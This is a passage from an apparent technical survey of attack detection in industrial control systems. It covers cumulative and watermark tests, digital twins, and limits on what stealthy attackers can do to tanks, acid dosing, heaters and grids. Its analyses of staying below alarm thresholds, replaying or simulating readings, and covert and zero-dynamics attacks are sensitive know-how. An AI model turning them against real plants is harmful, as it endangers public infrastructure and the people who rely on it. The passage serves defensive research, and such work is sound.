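Noise makes the problem worse when the test ignores the sign of the residual. Suppose each level reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. The average size of the residual is then about 0.56 mm even when nothing is wrong, so *δ* has to be more than ten times as large as before. The drift of 0.1 mm a second raises that average by less than 0.01 mm, and the test will almost certainly miss it. A two-sided test solves this by keeping separate totals for positive and negative residuals:

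*S*⁺(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*⁺(*k*) + *r*(*k*) − *δ*)

*S*⁻(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*⁻(*k*) − *r*(*k*) − *δ*)

Random errors in opposite directions now mostly cancel, while a steady drift still accumulates. With the original *δ* of 0.05 mm and threshold of 5 mm, this version would normally detect the drift within about 100 seconds.

Cumulative tests were well known long before most of this research, but few designers of attack detectors used them. Of the 45 earlier lines of work that Urbina and colleagues tabulated, 33 used single-step tests, including five with ambiguous descriptions. Only 14 used tests that took past residuals into account, including two that used both kinds.

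In their own plant, they set both tests to a 1% probability of false alarm. Both detected the false high pH readings, but only the cumulative test detected the attack on the acid pump. The limits that Haider and colleagues tested on simulated grid controllers had the same weakness to slow drift as the single-step test.

The survey describes two further checks that do not depend on residuals. One recalculates the command the controller should have sent and compares it with the command it sent. The other predicts whether the process is about to exceed a safety limit, such as the maximum pressure in a tank. Neither helps much if its input readings are false.

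### Recognising the sensor by its noise

A different kind of check examines the noise, or small random errors, in a sensor's readings. An ultrasonic level sensor, for example, sends a pulse of sound towards the water and times the echo. Tiny differences in materials and construction can give two sensors of the same model slightly different noise patterns.

In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) tested whether these patterns could identify individual sensors. They studied 44 sensors of six types, of which 23 were cheap ultrasonic sensors and 21 were industrial sensors in water-treatment and water-distribution testbeds. They measured how each sensor's noise varied over time and at different frequencies, then trained a program to recognise the pattern. The program identified sensors with 90 to 97% accuracy.

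This method can detect an attacker who replaces a sensor, swaps two sensors or sends made-up readings without realistic noise. It can also detect a cut cable if the system keeps reporting a constant value, since a real sensor's readings always vary slightly. It doesn't require a model of the whole plant or any change to the sensor.

However, the movement of the water also affects the readings, so Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa collected data from level sensors only when the tank level was constant. A year later, in *NoisePrint*, Ahmed, Qadeer and colleagues (2018) subtracted the expected value from each reading and built a combined fingerprint from the noise of the sensor and the process during normal operation. This method again requires a model, to calculate the expected values.

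A replay attack can pass the noise check because the old readings contain the sensor's real noise. The 2017 paper acknowledges this and adds that a powerful attacker could learn to imitate the noise. Its claim that other stealthy attacks will inevitably change the noise pattern seems too strong, because adding a smooth, slowly growing error to live readings leaves the noise almost the same. In the tank, the cumulative test could catch that error even if the fingerprint looked normal.

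### Digital twins

Much of the recent work on process models uses the term "digital twin". NIST's *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025) defines one broadly as an electronic representation of a real-world entity, which may be a physical object or a process. In plant security, the term usually means a model that runs alongside the plant, receives its live data and predicts what should happen next.

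Operators may already have such a model for another purpose. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Digital twin innovation cuts energy costs in water purification*, for example, describes a digital twin that exchanges data in real time with a pilot purification plant.

A digital twin has to stay synchronized with the plant. If a simulation of the tank never used the sensor's readings after the start, its residual would include the full error in the reported level. With a reported rise of 0.4 mm a second, the residual would exceed a 5 mm threshold after about 50 seconds. But a 1% error in the flow estimate would also cause it to exceed the threshold after about 17 minutes, even without an attack.

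A common solution is the Kalman filter, which adds a fraction *K* of the residual to the prediction at each step. When *K* is 1, the simulation restarts from the reported level every second, as in the earlier example, and the drift produces a residual of 0.1 mm. When *K* is 0.01, the residual grows towards 10 mm, and even a single-step test raises an alarm after about 70 seconds. However, a 10% error in the flow estimate would then also produce a lasting residual of up to 5 mm. A small *K* therefore exposes slow drifts but requires a more accurate model.

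Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, built a twin from a linear state-space model and a Kalman filter. They fitted the model to seven days of normal data from SWaT and 14 days from WADI, a water-distribution testbed. Their test compares the last 60 residuals with the normal distribution of residuals. For a single sensor, it calculates

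*D* = ½ (*s*²/*σ*² + *m*²/*σ*² − 1 − ln(*s*²/*σ*²))

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the recent residuals and *σ* is their normal standard deviation. *D* is zero if the recent residuals have a mean of zero and their usual spread, and it grows as either changes. With several sensors, the full formula also compares how the residuals vary together. It can therefore detect false readings that look normal on each sensor but break the usual relationship between them.

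The test flagged 76.6% of the attack data from SWaT but only 50.5% from WADI, where three of the 15 attacks changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. It scored slightly higher overall than the best neural-network detector in the comparison and took 0.12 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, compared with 75.3 for the neural network. Kreso and colleagues warn that a major change in how the plant is running may cause temporary false alarms, because the linear model describes steady operation.

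Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, used a neural network as the digital twin and a two-sided cumulative test to raise alarms. The network predicts readings 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead, and the test accumulates a score based on the size of the residuals and how they grow over those steps. The researchers also delayed the twin's data by 10 steps to see whether poor communications would stop it from detecting attacks.

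| Data | Attacks detected, normal data feed | False alarm rate | Attacks detected, delayed feed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 35 of 35 | 1.65% |
| HAI (industrial control testbed) | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 49 of 50 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL (simulated water network) | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 4 of 5 | 1.67% |

Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that the delay can make attacks more visible. The BATADAL result is weak evidence for this, since it rests on two extra detections and the false alarm rate more than tripled. A single alarm at any time during an attack counted as a detection, so a detector that raises more alarms is more likely to detect an attack by chance. There is better evidence that the delay did not stop the system from working. A very short attack could still escape detection, because the test needs time to accumulate evidence.

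The study assumes that the attacker cannot alter the twin, which may be hard to guarantee. A twin also gives an attacker a new target. According to MeriTalk, NIST's report warns that twins collect measurements in one place and can allow remote control of equipment.

A digital twin that learns from plant data can also learn false data. *BALLAST* (2026) addresses this by checking a learned twin against a separate conservation equation. For one tank, the equation uses the state of the inlet valve and the outlet pump, with normal flows of 2.5 and 1.8 cubic metres an hour. If the twin matches the sensors but the equation does not hold, the system flags the sensor data as false and the twin as having learned it. If the twin and sensors disagree but the equation holds, the system flags the twin as wrong.

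The second conclusion is less reliable because an attacker could falsify several readings so that the water still appears to balance, leading the operator to distrust an accurate twin. The equation is still a useful second check because it doesn't need training on data that an attacker may have altered.

Most of the evidence that digital twins can detect attacks comes from recorded data, simulations and small testbeds. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Cyber-Physical System Detection in Water Treatment Infrastructure*, Chen, Rowles and Haddad (2026) report more than 92% accuracy at detecting and classifying attacks on chemical dosing pumps, but all the attacks were simulated, and they call for more realistic plant models. Researchers from NIST and the University of Michigan detected attacks on a real 3D printer in their laboratory by combining a twin with machine learning and human expertise.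 Johns Hopkins APL's *Developing Cybersecurity Solutions for Industrial Infrastructures* (2023) describes a test at a local water-treatment plant, where the twin was one part of a system that also monitored the network and computers.

An operator also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins*, write that current methods cannot distinguish between types of attack and often rely on shutting down the whole system. Shutdowns are costly, so a plant that relies on them has a strong reason to set its alarm thresholds high, which lets a stealthy attacker falsify readings by larger amounts without being detected.

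## How far an undetected attacker can push a plant

To choose an alarm threshold sensibly, an operator needs to know how much damage an undetected attacker could do at each setting. Researchers have measured this on a water-treatment plant, a pair of small heaters and a simulated grid. They have also worked out when an attack leaves no trace in the readings, so that no threshold would help.

### Why detection rates mislead

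Researchers usually evaluate a detector on a fixed set of attacks, plotting the share it catches against its false alarm rate at several thresholds. Urbina and colleagues object that when the operator lowers the threshold, an adaptive adversary makes smaller changes to the data to stay below it. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so it can't show which of two detectors is better or whether a lower threshold was worth the extra false alarms.

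Good results against random attacks can also give false confidence. A linear model caught every random attack on the acid-dosing stage, but even a more detailed model did not stop an adaptive attacker from making the water acidic enough to cause damage.

### Measuring damage instead

Urbina and colleagues therefore replaced the detection rate with a measure of harm. They pick a quantity that matters for safety, such as the pH, and calculate the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause in it per unit of time. They plot this against the expected time between false alarms, and each threshold gives one point on the curve. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

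The average time between false alarms is the plant's running time without attacks divided by the number of alarms. The deviation is measured by letting the adaptive adversary push as far as the test allows at every step. This attacker does not plan ahead, and one that does might do somewhat more damage in a process with long delays.

For a tank's level sensor, the limits are easy to work out. Under a single-step test with threshold *τ*, the attacker can add an error of up to *τ* every second, so after *n* seconds

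largest error = *nτ*

Under a cumulative test with allowance *δ*, the attacker can use up the threshold once, but after that can add only *δ* a second:

largest error = *τ* + *nδ*

With a threshold of 5 mm and an allowance of 0.05 mm, as in the earlier tank, the error after one minute can reach 300 mm under the single-step test but only 8 mm under the cumulative test. Doubling the threshold to 10 mm doubles the possible error under the single-step test but adds only 5 mm under the cumulative test.

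*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures of how far an undetected attacker can push a plant. Some describe the full range of conditions the attacker could bring about, or how close that range comes to a dangerous condition. Others give the probability that the plant leaves its safe limits. Like the measure of Urbina and colleagues, most calculate the greatest damage possible without raising an alarm and assume that the attacker knows the whole system. Few real attackers know that much, so the results are worst cases.

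### Acid and water levels

In the acid-dosing stage, Urbina and colleagues compared a linear model with two nonlinear ones, each with the cumulative test. They ran ten undetected attacks, which lasted about four minutes on average. The attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH below 5, the damaging level, when the detector used the linear model or the simpler nonlinear one, and more than five minutes when it used the most complex model.

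No model prevented the damage, since the attacker always got below pH 5 given enough time. The extra two minutes help only if something other than this test reveals the attack in the meantime, such as a second pH sensor or a person who notices how long the acid pump has been running.

The tank gave a better result. The attacker tries to make it overflow by reporting a level that rises too slowly. The controller closes the inlet valve when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. Filling starts at 0.5 metres, so if the reported level is accurate at the start, the attacker has to hide half of the rise to the overflow level.

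Urbina and colleagues tried 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. Under the single-step test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. Under the cumulative test, a threshold that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill.

The earlier tank, which fills at 0.5 mm a second, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose it has the same three levels. Under the single-step test, the attacker can keep reporting 0.5 metres while the tank fills, because the residual is only 0.5 mm each second, below the 5 mm threshold. The tank overflows after 20 minutes. Under the cumulative test, the reported level has to follow the real one much more closely, so it reaches 0.8 metres after about 11 minutes, and the controller closes the valve with the water at 0.84 metres.

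However, the error remains when the valve closes and can keep growing by 3 mm a minute while the tank empties and refills. After about 98 minutes it is large enough to cause an overflow. The cumulative test therefore only delays the attacker here too, though for much longer than in the acid stage. An operator who checked the level by hand every hour would find an error of up to 185 mm before any water spilled.

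### Signals from a working utility

Urbina and colleagues had recorded network traffic from an American water facility but could not attack it, so they calculated which false values would have passed each test over ten minutes. The results followed the same pattern as the formulas for the tank. Under the single-step test, a higher threshold let the attacker change a reading by more at every step. Under the cumulative test, the attacker soon used up the deviation that the threshold allowed, and raising the threshold made little difference.

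They then found 4,310 pairs of strongly correlated signals. For one pair, with a correlation of 0.9996, they fitted a model that used both signals to make predictions. This model limited what an attacker could do undetected more than a model of one signal alone did, whichever detection test was used.

This works only if the attacker controls just one of the two signals. A correlation in past data is also weaker evidence than a conservation law. Two pumps may run together for months because operators schedule them that way, and a change of schedule would look like an attack.

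### An experiment with two heaters

Calculated limits may not hold on real equipment, where the noise is irregular and the model is only approximate. In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) tested them on two small electric heaters that a controller kept at about 40 °C. The attacker knew the model and could see and alter both temperature readings, but had no access to the controller's internal values. The attack lasted half an hour.

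One study compared a single-step test with one that keeps a weighted average of past residuals. It set both thresholds to give the same time between false alarms, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Test | Calculated rise (°C) | Measured rise (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Weighted average of past residuals | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The calculations were off by little more than 1 °C in both cases, and the test with a memory cut the damage to a fifth. An earlier theoretical comparison, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), had a similar result. For two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, its upper limit on the attacker's effect is at least twice as high for a single-step test as for a cumulative one.

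Neither test raised an alarm, but Umsonst and Sandberg note that an operator looking at a graph of the test statistic would have become suspicious. The statistic normally fluctuates, but during the attack it settled just below the threshold, because that is where the attacker does the most damage. An attacker who imitated the normal variation would be less conspicuous but would do less damage.

With the weighted-average test, the heater settled at a new temperature instead of getting steadily hotter, because heaters lose heat to the room and the effect of a past error fades. A tank does not drift back to its old level in this way. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) gives the general condition for one class of systems: if the equations that link the residuals to the state of the plant are stable, an undetected sensor attack can move the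 plant only a limited distance, however long it lasts, though that distance may still be unsafe.

### False commands are harder to hide

An attacker who falsifies a sensor can choose a reading just inside the detector's threshold. A false command to a pump or generator, however, affects the readings only through the physical process, so the attacker has to predict its effect. Customer demand and random disturbances also change the readings, so the attacker must leave a margin for error to stay hidden, which reduces the damage.

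To hide false commands in the water-treatment plant, Urbina and colleagues would have had to switch the pumps on and off fast enough to break them, so they used a simulation of grid frequency instead. In the simulation, a controller tries to hold the frequency at 60 hertz while demand changes. To get a worst case, they let the attacker know the demand one step in advance, which the controller did not. The detector received the controller's original commands, not the false ones that reached the equipment.

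Even so, an autoregressive model allowed deviations about ten times as large as a model that also used the commands. The cumulative test again did better than the single-step test, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every two or three seconds.

How far the attacker could push the frequency also depended on the controller. With a proportional controller, which bases its correction on the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60 hertz. A proportional-integral controller adds a second correction that keeps growing as long as the error lasts, and it brought the frequency back to 60 hertz despite the false commands. The detector's model predicted that the growing correction would have an effect, so the attacker had to scale back the false commands, eventually to nothing, to avoid an alarm.

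This protection is incomplete. The frequency could still deviate sharply for a short time, and Urbina and colleagues warn that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can irreparably damage generators. Several integral controllers working in parallel can also make a grid unstable, so often only the central automatic generation control uses one.

Integral control does not correct a false sensor reading, because the controller works to bring the false value to its target. In the heater experiment, adding integral control nearly doubled the calculated worst-case temperature rise, from 4.8 to 9.1 °C, and the measured rise was 14 °C. But the attacker repeatedly set off the alarm, because the readings did not let them estimate accurately enough the running total of errors that integral control uses. Umsonst and Sandberg caution that an attacker who learned this total in some other way could do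 more damage than without integral control.

### Are the false alarms tolerable?

All these limits depend on how many false alarms an operator will accept, and most of the experiments used settings that would cause more false alarms than an operator could easily tolerate.

| Experiment | Time between false alarms | False alarms a day, for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Heaters | 20 seconds (nominal) | 4,320 |
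| Acid dosing | 30 seconds to 2 minutes | 720 to 2,880 |
| Grid frequency | Up to 6 minutes | 240 or more |
| Utility traffic | Up to 1,000 seconds | 86 or more |
| Tank, where the cumulative test prevented a spill | 170 minutes | 8 or 9 |

Only the tank comes close to a tolerable false alarm rate. Eight or nine false alarms a day may be acceptable for a single check, but a plant with 20 such checks would have about 170 a day. The single-check rate is also uncertain, because Urbina and colleagues ran the plant without attacks for only eight hours, so it rests on about three false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, the true average time between them could plausibly be anywhere from one to 13 hours.

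The problem is worse at the utility. Judging by the number of values stored in its controllers, it had at least 1,000 continuously varying signals. If each signal caused a false alarm every 1,000 seconds, the control room would receive about one false alarm a second.

The acid experiment therefore shows which model is best, but not how long an operator could hold off an attacker in practice. Keeping false alarms to a tolerable rate would require a higher threshold, which could let the pH fall below 5 sooner. Operators can defend processes like the tank better, because a cumulative test there can have a higher threshold with little drawback if the model is accurate enough for a small allowance.

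Designers usually assume that noise is normally distributed. In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) warn that when real noise doesn't fit this assumption, the false-alarm rate can be much higher than designers expect. For example, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27% if the noise is normal. If the noise has the same standard deviation but an unknown distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most about 11%. To guarantee 0.27%, the threshold would have to be about 19 standard deviations, which would give an attacker more than six times as much room. Renganathan and colleagues set thresholds using more general inequalities of this kind, and they also find that limiting false alarms gives an attacker more room.

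### Attacks that leave no trace

The attacks so far leave small residuals that a better model or a less noisy sensor might expose. Others leave none. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that an attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without an attack, starting from some other condition. In symbols,

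*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at all times *t*

where *y* stands for the readings, *x*₁ is the plant's true starting condition, *u* is the attack and *x*₂ is the other starting condition. Any program that works only from the model and these readings has to give the same answer in both cases, so a better algorithm would not help.

The theorem assumes a linear system, an exact model and no noise. An attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, and noise can also mask attacks that would otherwise be detectable.

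A check that compares readings over time is much harder to evade than one that uses readings from a single moment. The grid's residual test is the single-moment kind. It cannot detect a false command to a generator if the meters are accurate, because accurate readings always fit some state of the grid.

Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that if the angle of one generator on the standard 14-bus test grid was protected, a check based on how the grid changes over time could detect any falsification of the readings, however many the attacker changed. Dán and Sandberg needed to protect 13 meters to achieve this with the ordinary residual test. One angle is enough because the generator responds to the rest of the grid, so its movements over time reveal the state everywhere else. This holds for a perfect model without noise, but in a real grid, small measurement errors would probably make such an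 indirect reconstruction unreliable. The result also doesn't cover false commands.

An attacker who can interfere with the process may need to falsify very little data. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a thief who steals water from a reservoir in a model network with 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. The thief falsifies one sensor's readings and adjusts a pump to make up for the lost pressure elsewhere. The other six sensors report true values that look normal.

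### Hidden quantities that grow

Many plants have important quantities that no sensor measures. Anand and colleagues simulate seven connected tanks where the operator measures the level in one but cares about the level in another. False commands to the pumps keep the measured level close to normal while the other level changes a lot.

In the extreme case, an attacker changes the plant's internal state without changing the measured output at all. Engineers call this hidden motion the system's zero dynamics, where "zero" means that the output does not deviate from normal. No check that relies on the output can detect an attack that excites only this motion. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions of their theorem, these are the only undetectable attacks.

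For example, suppose a false command raises a measured quantity and a hidden one by the same amount. Each second, the hidden quantity loses 10% of its value and lowers the measured one by 20% of that value. The attacker can first move the hidden quantity with a push small enough to pass for noise, then choose commands that exactly offset the pull on the measured quantity, so that it stays still. These commands add 20% to the hidden quantity each second, so it grows by a net 10% a second and after 50 seconds is 117 times as large as it was after the first push.

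If the pull were a twentieth instead of a fifth, the hidden quantity would lose 10% a second and gain only 5%, so it would shrink to 8% of its starting value in 50 seconds. Both cases occur in practice. Eslami and Khorasani (2025) explain in *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* that the attack fades away in some systems, while in others the hidden quantity grows without limit and the output does not change. The flight control system of a fighter aircraft is an example of the second, dangerous kind.

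Digital control can create this weakness in a process that did not have it. A digital controller reads the output at fixed intervals, so an attack has to leave it unchanged only at those instants. According to *Robust Optimal Network Topology Switching for Zero Dynamics Attacks* (2024), sampling always adds at least one growing hidden motion if three or more stages of accumulation separate a command from the measured quantity.

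*Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) states that the original version of the attack requires an exact model of the control system, but that later researchers extended it to systems the attacker knows only approximately. An imperfect model therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

Sensor placement can determine whether an undetected attacker can destabilize a plant. Pasqualetti and colleagues studied a small grid with three generators in which the operator measured the first generator's angle and frequency. By manipulating the load at two buses, an attacker could make the other two generators unstable while the first ran normally. When the researchers replaced the frequency measurement with the voltage angle at another bus, undetectable attacks were still possible, but the only motions they could hide were ones that die away.

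### Recovering the true state

After an alarm, the operator still needs to know the true state of the plant. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that no method can guarantee recovering that state once half of the sensors give false readings.

Suppose a plant has ten sensors and an attacker controls five. The attacker can choose false values that all fit another possible state of the plant. Five readings then fit the true state and five fit the false one, and the operator cannot tell from the data which five to believe. More generally, an operator can correct *q* false sensors only if every two different states produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. With *p* sensors, *q* must therefore be less than *p*/2, so the operator can correct at most two false sensors out of five, or four out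 of ten.

Detecting false readings is easier than correcting them. In the three-line grid loop with four meters, any two false readings set off the alarm, but the operator can reliably correct a false reading only if the other three are accurate.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that in almost all linear systems, the operator can correct the maximum number of false readings after collecting readings for as many time steps as there are state variables. "Almost all" means that exceptions would be vanishingly rare if the numbers in the model were picked at random. Engineers don't design plants at random, so a real plant can be an exception. For example, if ten unconnected tanks have one level sensor each, the operator cannot correct even one false reading, because the other sensors provide no information about that tank.

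The proof assumes an exact model, no noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout, though the false values can be of any size. To recover the state, a program looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings, which can take impractically long in a large plant. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it may correct fewer false sensors. Finding how many false sensors a particular plant can tolerate is also hard, because the straightforward method may have to check every subset of sensors, and 40 sensors have about a trillion subsets. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) derives the corresponding conditions for an attacker who also controls some of the actuators.

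### An attacker with every sensor and actuator

An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators and knows the plant exactly can do, undetected, anything the equipment physically allows. The attacker sends false commands, calculates their effect on each reading and subtracts it, so the controller and the detector receive readings that match normal operation. Anand and colleagues call this a covert attack and describe it as provably undetectable, with unlimited possible damage in a linear model.

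An attacker often does not need full control. Anand and colleagues also describe a 14-bus grid with five generators, in which the operator measures six voltage angles. They count how many actuators an attacker would have to control to misuse a particular generator without changing any of those readings. The number ranges from two to six, depending on the generator, and such counts can change drastically when the grid's configuration changes.

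A covert attack is vulnerable mainly to errors in the attacker's knowledge of the plant. Suppose the attacker secretly doubles the inflow to the earlier tank, so that the level rises by an extra 0.5 mm a second, and subtracts an estimate of this rise from the sensor's reading. If the estimate is wrong by 10%, the error in the reported level grows by 0.05 mm a second, which equals the cumulative test's allowance, so the attack stays hidden. A 20% error would normally set off a two-sided cumulative test in less than two minutes. A level gauge that the attacker cannot reach would reveal the attack even if the estimate were exact, because it would show the water rising twice as fast as the main sensor reported.

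## Checks that add a secret signal or change the system

All the checks described so far compare readings with a prediction, so an attacker who can work out the prediction can send readings that match it. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that these passive checks can fail against attackers who know the model and have access to some of the system's inputs and outputs. They propose active detection, in which the defender exposes attacks by using any available freedom in how the system is run. The defender can add a small random signal to the commands, change the electrical properties of a grid, or silence a sensor at moments the attacker cannot foresee. Each method interferes slightly with the system.

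### Why replayed readings pass

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed replay attacks in 2009. Their attacker records every sensor reading while the plant is running steadily, then plays the recording back while sending harmful commands. The attacker needs no model of the plant. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares the attack to intruders replaying old security video during a break-in.

The plant in their analysis has a linear model, a Kalman filter and a chi-squared test. For one sensor, the test statistic is

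*g*(*k*) = Σ *r*(*i*)² / *σ*², summed over the last *T* steps

where *r*(*i*) is the residual at step *i* and *σ* is its normal standard deviation. In normal operation *g* averages *T*.

When the replay starts, the recording does not match the filter's current estimate, so an alarm seems likely. But the filter corrects its estimate using the readings it receives, and the controller bases its commands on that estimate. Both therefore drift back towards what they were doing during the recording. At each step, the remaining mismatch changes by the factor

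(*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*)

where *A*, *B* and *C* come from the plant's model, *K* is the filter's correction, *L* is the controller's rule for turning an estimate into a command, and *I* is the identity table, which leaves a list unchanged. If this factor makes the mismatch shrink, the residuals become copies of the old ones, and the test detects the replay no more often than it raises false alarms. If it makes the mismatch grow, the chance of detection approaches 100%, as Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*.

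### A random signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, later named physical watermarking, adds a small random amount to every command. Genuine readings then show the effect of the latest random amounts, while a recording shows the effect of old ones.

Suppose the controller of the earlier tank can vary the inflow, and each extra litre a second raises the level by 0.5 mm. The sensor is exact, but uneven flow disturbs the level by a random amount each second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The controller adds a random watermark to the inflow with a standard deviation of 0.2 litres a second, which also moves the level by about 0.1 mm. The detector subtracts the known effect of each watermark value, leaving only the disturbance, whose variance is 0.01 mm².

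During a replay, the detector subtracts the current watermark from readings that contain an old one. The residual consists of two unrelated watermarks and an old disturbance, so its variance is 0.03 mm². If the test uses the last 20 residuals, *g* averages 20 in normal operation and 60 during the replay.

The watermark also makes control less accurate. Mo and Sinopoli's controller minimises a weighted average of squared deviations and squared commands. For a single command, the watermark increases this average by

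Δ*J* = (*V* + *B*²*S*)*q*

where *q* is the watermark's variance, *V* is the weight on commands, and *S* reflects the future cost of a deviation. The rise in *g* during a replay is also proportional to *q*, so doubling the variance doubles both the cost and the rise. If there are several actuators, the best watermark for a given cost varies them all together in one fixed pattern.

A weaker watermark disturbs the system less but takes longer to reveal an attack. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that a replay makes the residuals correlate with the watermark, and a detector can test for this directly. In the tank, if each window of readings has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, such a test needs roughly 10 seconds of readings for an even chance of catching a replay. With a watermark a tenth as large, it needs about 16 minutes. The 10-second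 test also runs more often, so at the same false-alarm rate per window, it would raise almost nine false alarms a day.

### Attackers who simulate the plant

If there is no watermark, an attacker who has a model of the plant and knows the control rule can fake readings without recording real ones. The attacker simulates the plant, adds random disturbances of the usual size and reports the result. The simulated readings have the same statistical properties as real ones, so no test of the readings can tell them apart.

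Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) proved in *Dynamic Watermarking* that a watermark can prevent this even if the attacker controls every sensor. The attacker may know the watermark's distribution, but not the values the actuator draws from it. The actuator runs two tests. The first subtracts the watermark's effect from the residual and checks that the remaining variance equals that of the disturbances. The second leaves the watermark in and checks that the variance equals that of the disturbances and watermark combined. For the tank, these variances should be 0.01 and 0.02 mm², respectively.

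| Readings the detector receives | Variance with watermark subtracted (mm²) | Variance with watermark left in (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Replayed | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Simulated, normal disturbances | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Simulated, no disturbances | 0.010 | 0 |
| Genuine, with disturbances partly replaced | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The fourth row shows why the first test is not enough on its own. A simulation without disturbances passes it only because the missing watermark happens to leave an error of exactly the right size, but fails the second test.

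In the last row, the attacker can see the true level and tries to replace the real disturbances with invented ones. But when the water rises 0.2 mm more than expected, the attacker cannot tell how much of the rise came from the watermark. The best guess is half, and the errors in this guess show up in both tests. Satchidanandan and Kumar simulated an attacker who used this strategy on a different plant. The test statistic started to climb at about step 4,500, when the attack began.

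Their proof relies on this inability to separate the two signals. Let *v*(*k*) be the error that the false readings add to the disturbance at step *k*. If the readings pass both tests, *v* is uncorrelated with the watermark. The attacker sees only the sum of the watermark and the disturbance, so *v* cannot be correlated with the disturbance alone. An error that is uncorrelated with both could only increase the variance in the first test. To pass, its average square must therefore approach zero:

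(1/*T*) Σ *v*(*k*)² → 0 as *T* grows without limit

In a stable plant, where the effect of past errors fades, the average squared difference between the reported and true readings also approaches zero. But in a tank, an error that shrinks over time can satisfy the formula and still add up to a badly wrong level.

The theorem also concerns an infinitely long test, but a real detector has to use a limited window. Satchidanandan and Kumar warn that averaging over a long period would hide an attacker who acts in short bursts. They point out that an attacker may behave honestly for a long time before attacking, so a detector can never conclude that a sensor is safe and stop testing it.

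### What the watermark does not cover

The guarantee requires that the plant is linear with known, constant parameters, that communications are secure, and that the attacker does not control the actuator. The operator can make the watermark as small as they like only if the disturbances are normally distributed. For other distributions, Satchidanandan and Kumar's extension requires a watermark with the same size and distribution as the disturbances. Adding it increases the standard deviation of the total disturbance by 41%.

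An attacker who can read the commands on their way to the actuator learns the watermark and can include its effect in simulated readings. In a covert attack, the attacker sends false commands and subtracts their effect from the real readings, which doesn't require knowing the watermark. The subtraction leaves the system's response to the watermark unchanged, so the readings pass both tests.

A watermark also adds little protection against small errors added to live readings, because those readings already contain the right response to the watermark. If an attacker makes the tank's reported level drift by 0.01 mm a second, the variance in the first test rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101 mm², which would take about two days to detect at the same 0.1% setting. By then the reported level would be wrong by almost 2 metres. A two-sided cumulative test could find the drift in under half an hour, so an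 operator who uses a watermark still needs a cumulative test.

Liu, Mo and Johansson survey attempts to overcome these limits. One algorithm learns the plant's parameters while it generates the watermark, so the operator does not have to know them in advance. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues found that the original scheme misses attackers who exploit knowledge of the physical process, and proposed using several watermarks instead of one.

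Another scheme marks the readings instead of the commands. Each sensor's output passes through a filter, and a matching filter at the receiving end restores the original value. Liu, Mo and Johansson report that the filters do not degrade control when there is no attack. But the scheme protects the readings only between the two filters, so an attacker who deceives the sensor itself can evade the check.

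### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of detection delay, using a robot whose controller relies on a camera that records colour and depth. In 30 episodes, the controller received images from another run that had started in the same state, while the robot kept moving. The detector caught none of these replays without a watermark. Adding one allowed it to catch 29, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds.

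That is strong evidence that the watermark made the difference. With only 30 episodes, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the robot's speed. At half a metre a second, it would travel about 60 cm before the alarm, which may be too far if a person is standing nearby.

*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarking to nonlinear plants. In its simulation, a replay begins after 70 seconds, and without a watermark the test statistic never reaches the threshold. The study also includes 1,000 simulations with each of two types of watermark. Designing for detection and control together raised the detection rate, shortened the delay, and kept the loss of control performance within a preset limit.

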